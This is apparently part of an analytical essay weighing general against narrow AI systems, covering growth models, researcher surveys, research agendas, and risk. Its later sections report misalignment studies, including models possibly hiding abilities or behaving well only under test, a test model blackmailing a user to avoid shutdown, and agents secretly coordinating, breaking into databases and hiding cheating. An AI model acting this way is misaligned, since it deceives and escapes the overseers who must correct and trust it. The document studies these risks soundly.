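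The main problem for choosing between general and narrow systems is that breadth, autonomy and copying all change together between the two worlds. A robotaxi fits neither world, because it is narrow but drives itself and runs on software that its developer can copy. Sytsma cites Gwern's case for agents, but that case was only about autonomy.

If companies built thousands of narrow systems that ran without supervision and together covered every job, those systems would score the same as Agent World, because the formula counts only how much human labor is replaced. They might score higher, since specialists often need less computing per task and the score depends heavily on the conversion rate. The score would leave out the cost of building and connecting them, but it also leaves out the cost of developing a general agent. A broad assistant that needed a person to approve all its work would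 belong in Tool World. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of the value of replacing people across the whole economy, whether with one kind of system or thousands.

RAND's model treats all labor as the same, so it couldn't show how much the remaining 10% of the work mattered if the narrow systems covered only 90%. Showing that requires a model with separate tasks.

### The value of the last tasks

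Imagine a clinic where every patient needs a scan, a diagnosis and an injection from a nurse, and the staff can do 100 of each per day. If AI makes scans and diagnoses instant and free, the clinic can still treat only 100 patients a day. Retraining some of the other staff as nurses would let it treat more patients, but injections would remain the limit. Economists call a limiting task like the injections a weak link.

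A whole economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At zero, the economy is as rigid as the clinic. At 1 or above, no task is essential. Suppose machines take over tasks that now make up a share *s* of all costs and do them in unlimited amounts, while the output of every other task stays the same. If *σ* is below 1, total output is multiplied by:

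**(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))**

| Share of costs automated | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti set *σ* to 0.3, though 0.5 is also common. With either value, most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. If *σ* is 0.5, automating the first half of the work doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. As automated tasks get cheaper, the remaining ones also become a larger share of total costs, so buyers will pay more for machines that can do them.

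This is a strong economic argument for human-level breadth. If specialists could do half of the work and a general system could do 90%, the economy would be twice as large with the general system as with the specialists at a *σ* of 0.3, and five times as large at a *σ* of 0.5. These figures are upper limits because they assume infinitely productive machines.

But a general system may not be able to do the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A language model with human-level knowledge of both jobs would still need a very good robot to do either.

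Some of the last tasks left to automate may not matter much for growth either. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. An economy could automate all the bottleneck work, leave some supplementary work to people, and keep growing as its computing power grew. If that is right, AI would need to be able to do all the bottleneck work, but wouldn't need every human ability.

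Specialists can also fill gaps, as they have in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. With a lower value of *σ*, the figure is 57%. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year. Still, it suggests that using machines for more tasks has raised productivity much more than using better machines for the same tasks. Most of those machines were narrow, like the combine harvester and the welding robot.

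The weak-link argument therefore supports covering more tasks, but it doesn't show whether one general system or many narrow ones should cover them. The break-even formula is more useful for that choice, and it favors a general system for tasks that are too rare to justify the cost of a dedicated tool.

The benefit of automating the last tasks may also be a long way off. Jones and Tonetti simulated economies where people must always do 3% of tasks and economies where machines eventually do everything. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, the two economies look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always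 need people.

The risks from AI may arrive before the faster growth does. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, while an attacker only has to break one. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before AI was broad enough to transform the economy.

### A cautious estimate and a high one

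In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Matthew Barnett predicts in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* that automating all remote work would at least double GDP and would probably increase it more than tenfold.

The two estimates assume that AI could affect similar shares of the economy. Arnon thinks generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, while Barnett estimates that people could do 34% of job tasks remotely. They disagree mainly about what happens within that share. Barnett assumes that AI does all of the remote work and that companies have it do 100 to 1,000 times as much of that work as people do now.

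Barnett's lower figure uses a *σ* of 0.5. The weak-link formula alone would then give about a 1.5-fold increase, but Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which brings the total increase to nearly twofold. With a *σ* of 0.3, the same assumptions would give a total increase of about 1.5-fold.

The tenfold figure uses a *σ* of 10, which makes remote work a very good substitute for everything else. Barnett's main evidence is that American GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers started working from home. That shows many tasks could move online, such as a routine doctor's appointment, but not that a thousand times as many video calls could replace surgery. The lower figure therefore seems much more plausible.

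The United States already spends 1.4% of GDP a year on AI computing infrastructure, almost as much as Arnon expects AI to add to yearly output by 2035. Some of that computing serves customers abroad, and hardware spending may fall. If these two factors make little difference, either Arnon's estimate is too low or investors will earn a poor return on much of the money.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses both cautious and high assumptions in the same model, which makes the role of breadth easier to see. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells general models, but the paper doesn't identify any scenario as the most likely.

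| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving when people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of work AI can affect grows 2.5-fold, the share of that work done with AI triples, and the cost saving roughly doubles. Breadth therefore explains only part of the difference in GDP. A general system that could affect half of all work would add little to GDP if businesses rarely used it or if it saved them almost nothing.

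In this model, AI that cuts the cost of a task by a third raises productivity by the same amount whether it assists a worker or does the task alone. RAND's Tool World leaves out the gain from assisting workers. Automation can still raise GDP more than assistance does, because it leads businesses to invest in more capital. The extreme scenario assumes that AI does 90% of its tasks without a worker.

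### Research or ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work should be worth more than automating research. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from buying more equipment, improving management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for research. Their argument weakens the case for relying on a few excellent scientific specialists like AlphaFold, which might provide much of AI's value without human-level breadth if most of that value came from research.

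They also think that automating research takes more breadth than people expect. They judged that only six of 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in a US government database can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They expect that by the time AI can do all 14, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

A reply titled *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives reasons why AI research could be automated earlier. AI researchers are expensive to employ, and their companies have detailed records of their work to train AI on. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. Governments might also want to automate chip design or military research first, even if automating ordinary work would add more to GDP.

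The mathematical proofs that general models produced in 2026 suggest that at least some research is easier to automate than much ordinary work. But mathematics doesn't need a laboratory, so it is a poor guide to how soon AI could do a medical scientist's whole job.

Economic models differ greatly in how they treat research. In RAND's model, all technological improvements come from research, so replacing researchers with agents has an enormous effect. If Erdil and Barnett are right about how much growth comes from other sources, that effect is too large. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They think this estimate is probably too low, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation can speed each other up.

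## What researchers conclude about priorities

Economic models can estimate how much AI might add to output, but they leave out most of the dangers and can't show what a laboratory or government should build next. AI researchers know more about the technology than most people, so their opinions are useful, though weaker evidence than measurements. Researchers can understand how a network learns without knowing what it will cost or how businesses will use it, and many have jobs that depend on the field's priorities.

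Answers can also change greatly with the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. Neither question specified whether one system or many would do the work.

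### Surveys on AGI as the goal

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked more directly about the field's aims in a survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

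One survey question contrasted pursuing AGI directly with designing systems that have an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Teun van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents prioritized the acceptable balance and 23% prioritized AGI. This doesn't show that three quarters of researchers prefer narrow systems, because a laboratory could pursue AGI and also insist on an acceptable balance, and hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable one. In the same survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems.

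Another result got more press attention. Landymore reports in *Tip the Scales* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a forecast about a method, so respondents could believe it and still want AGI. It is also old for this field, since they answered before general models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and well before the research proofs of 2026.

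The survey's questions about reasoning bear more directly on the choice between broad and narrow systems. Of the about 260 people who answered them, 47% thought it essential for research to focus on human-level reasoning, and 42.8% said the same of reasoning in specific domains. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, and most wanted both. In total, 88.6% rated a focus on human-level reasoning essential or valuable, and 92.4% gave one of those ratings to a focus on reasoning in specific domains.

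More recent statements are mostly about speed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatures show that many insiders are worried, but not what share of researchers hold this view, because only people who agree with a letter sign it.

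### Competing research goals

The leading laboratories still aim for human-level breadth or more. Their best economic argument is that thousands of rare tasks can share one fixed cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds a safety argument in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. As evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, Amodei says that it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June to release them generally, when it had better safeguards against hacking.

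But every competitor can make the same argument, so it can justify a race that none of them would have chosen. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The argument also supports being in the lead more than it supports building general systems. If the most influential AI products were specialists, it would be a reason to build the best specialists.

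Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of AGI with one they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new, which avoids testing an endless list of skills.

However, the proposal leaves "useful" undefined, and "anything people can do" is about as broad as AGI, though it describes what the system can learn rather than what it already knows. A laboratory might pursue the goal by training an even larger general model, since broad training often makes new tasks easier to learn. Researchers would also have to correct for what a system already knew, as Chollet proposed, because a model that had memorized a task would otherwise seem to learn it instantly.

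Goldfeder and colleagues also want laboratories to try a wider variety of methods, partly because most current models produce text one token at a time. Small errors then build up, as they do in tasks with several steps. With an average of one error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be entirely right only 37% of the time. But this assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, and models that can write long, correct proofs are evidently not limited in this way. Variety is still useful because nobody knows which method will work best in ten years.

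Belova and colleagues would fund societies of small models for particular fields. They argue that only a few rich organizations can afford to train the largest models, whereas many more could train a small one on textbooks, research articles and private reports. They expect that adding specialists would bring a society steadily closer to AGI's breadth, until a single giant model was no longer needed. However, nobody has tested a working society. The approach also requires writing down a field's structure, which is practical for drug interactions but much harder for judging which patient in a waiting room looks most unwell.

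In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should state specific goals, pursue many different ones instead of a single one, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. They say the term "AGI" gives a false impression of agreement and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. With a specific goal, such as missing fewer drug interactions, a hospital could check whether a system met it.

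Specific goals work less well for rare tasks, because nobody can list them all in advance. Much of the value of ChatEHR at Stanford came from requests that no planning committee would have thought of. A company could also stop using the word "AGI" and keep building the same models. The proposal would therefore make the most difference to funders, who could require applicants to explain what their system should do and for whom.

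### Risk as a cost of breadth

These proposals differ partly because their supporters disagree about how dangerous broad systems are. The break-even formula should include expected harm. Nobody knows the real probability of harm, but if the general system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100,000 of damage each time it handled a billing code, such as by leaking patient records, and the specialist would have avoided that damage, the specialist would save another 10 cents per use on average. Added to the 4.5 cents it already saves, that would lower its break-even point from 5.6 million uses a year to about 1.7 million.

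A model with more uses is more expensive to test. Suppose a model has 1,000 uses and its developer retrains it to fix a fault in one of them. Retraining can affect any of the others. When Tu and colleagues tuned a model on physics, its scores on unrelated tests fell sharply. A careful developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for all 1,000 uses, while the maker of a separate tool would only have to retest that tool and its connections to others.

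A general system's users also share its failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If they use unrelated tools, about ten hospitals will have a failure, and almost certainly fewer than 50 will. If they all use one model that fails everywhere or nowhere, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will fail in the same year. This is much worse if hospitals rely on sending patients to each other. Broderick had a similar worry in 1997 about identical copies of a knowledge base. But the developer of a shared model can fix a fault for everyone at once, and specialist products also share failures if their developers adapted them from the same general model.

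Narrow systems also have risks. Each connection between tools is another place for mistakes or attacks, and it may be unclear who is to blame when something goes wrong. For example, if a scan reader labels a shadow "uncertain" and the billing tool treats that as a diagnosis, both suppliers can say their product worked as designed. AAAI lists this problem as an open research question and asks whether clear requirements for each component would help.

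A specialist system can also be extremely dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had changed a molecule-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Making the chemicals would have been much harder than designing them. But the program had neither breadth nor much autonomy, and the same is true of the software specialist that Jones imagines helping a hacker.

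Breadth creates a particular problem with misuse, because the same model serves biologists, potential terrorists and people who want help with a lease. Amodei says that Anthropic's biology filters block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point for their own models. Some wrongful blocking is unavoidable when dangerous requests are rare. If ten of every million biology questions are dangerous, a filter that catches all ten but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block about 20,000 harmless questions, or 2,000 for each dangerous one. A billing tool that can't answer questions about viruses doesn't need the filter. A specialist biology model does, though its developer could also sell it only to laboratories it has checked.

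### How well anyone can measure the risk

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, differs from misuse, which requires a person with bad intentions. Anthropic assessed misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report also covers two other threats, automated research and development and chemical and biological weapons, but less formally.

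Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment remained. It also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might be better at hiding their abilities than it believes, or might change suddenly as they get larger. They might recognize tests more often than it thinks and behave well because of that. Or they might be misaligned only in situations the tests don't cover.

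METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

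The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work. They say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review, which covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development and drew on extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

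The argument that an AI system is safe because it is too limited to do serious harm gets weaker with every new general model. For a narrow system such as a hospital's billing tool, it could remain true for as long as the hospital uses the tool. This is probably the best safety argument for narrow systems, though it doesn't cover those whose one skill is dangerous. Autonomy matters at least as much as ability, and Anthropic's report lists misalignment under autonomy.

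Other researchers also doubt that current methods can measure these risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled ways to measure whether a system might undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass the tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic warns scores can also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged.

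Weak tests can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many tests of "scheming", or secret misbehavior by AI, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In an Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. The designers of such tests reply that extreme cases show what a model can do. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often the behavior would happen in ordinary use.

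The developer has to pay for all this testing, and sometimes for delays. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that evaluators should assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of checking one model when it goes on sale. This makes sense because employees may use a powerful model for months before the public can. METR had already tried the approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators can assess four companies much more easily than the makers of a thousand specialist systems, although most of those systems would need far less checking.

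### Tools instead of autonomous generalists

If nobody can measure the danger well, one response is to avoid building the most dangerous kind of system. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who help lead the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recommend powerful tools that stay under human control. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, breadth and intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these, such as AlphaFold, a robotaxi or the hospital's assistant, but hold back those that have all three until people know how to control them.

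To enforce this, Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if they had been careful.

People could keep most of the benefits of breadth, but they would give up whatever they would have gained by replacing human workers. In RAND's comparison, that gain is up to 3.8 percentage points of growth a year under assumptions that favor replacement.

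Keeping tools from becoming agents would be difficult. As with Drexler's services, buyers could add the autonomy that the developer left out, and if Gwern is right, competition would encourage them to. Limits on computing also go out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, regulators would have to lower the limit by a factor of 81 over four years to keep blocking the same systems. They would also need other countries to cooperate.

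### Facts, values and who bears the risk

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could give a society of small models and a general model the same budget and compare their work. They could also hide a fault in a model and see whether evaluators who didn't know about it could find it. Whether current methods will lead to AGI is also a factual question, but the only way to answer it may be to keep developing them.

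Whether AI agents act of their own volition matters less than it seems to, because database owners need protection from hacking either way. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), whose two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, expresses doubt that agents do. It discusses an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents communicated secretly on message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The writers think the agents had learned these tactics rather than chosen them, but they agree that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

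Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose building a general system quickly would bring a leukemia cure five years sooner but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe. A patient with leukemia might want to go ahead, while a healthy parent of young children might not. They give different weights to people who are ill now and people who would be harmed later, and better tests wouldn't change that.

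The people who decide also don't bear all of the risk. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would therefore lose money by buying a safeguard that cost $5 billion a year and removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion a year in expected harm. Strict liability would make the company pay for damage only up to its $1 trillion value. The gap could be even wider for a company that makes a narrow system, since a five-person firm selling a dangerous biology tool would have almost nothing to lose by comparison.
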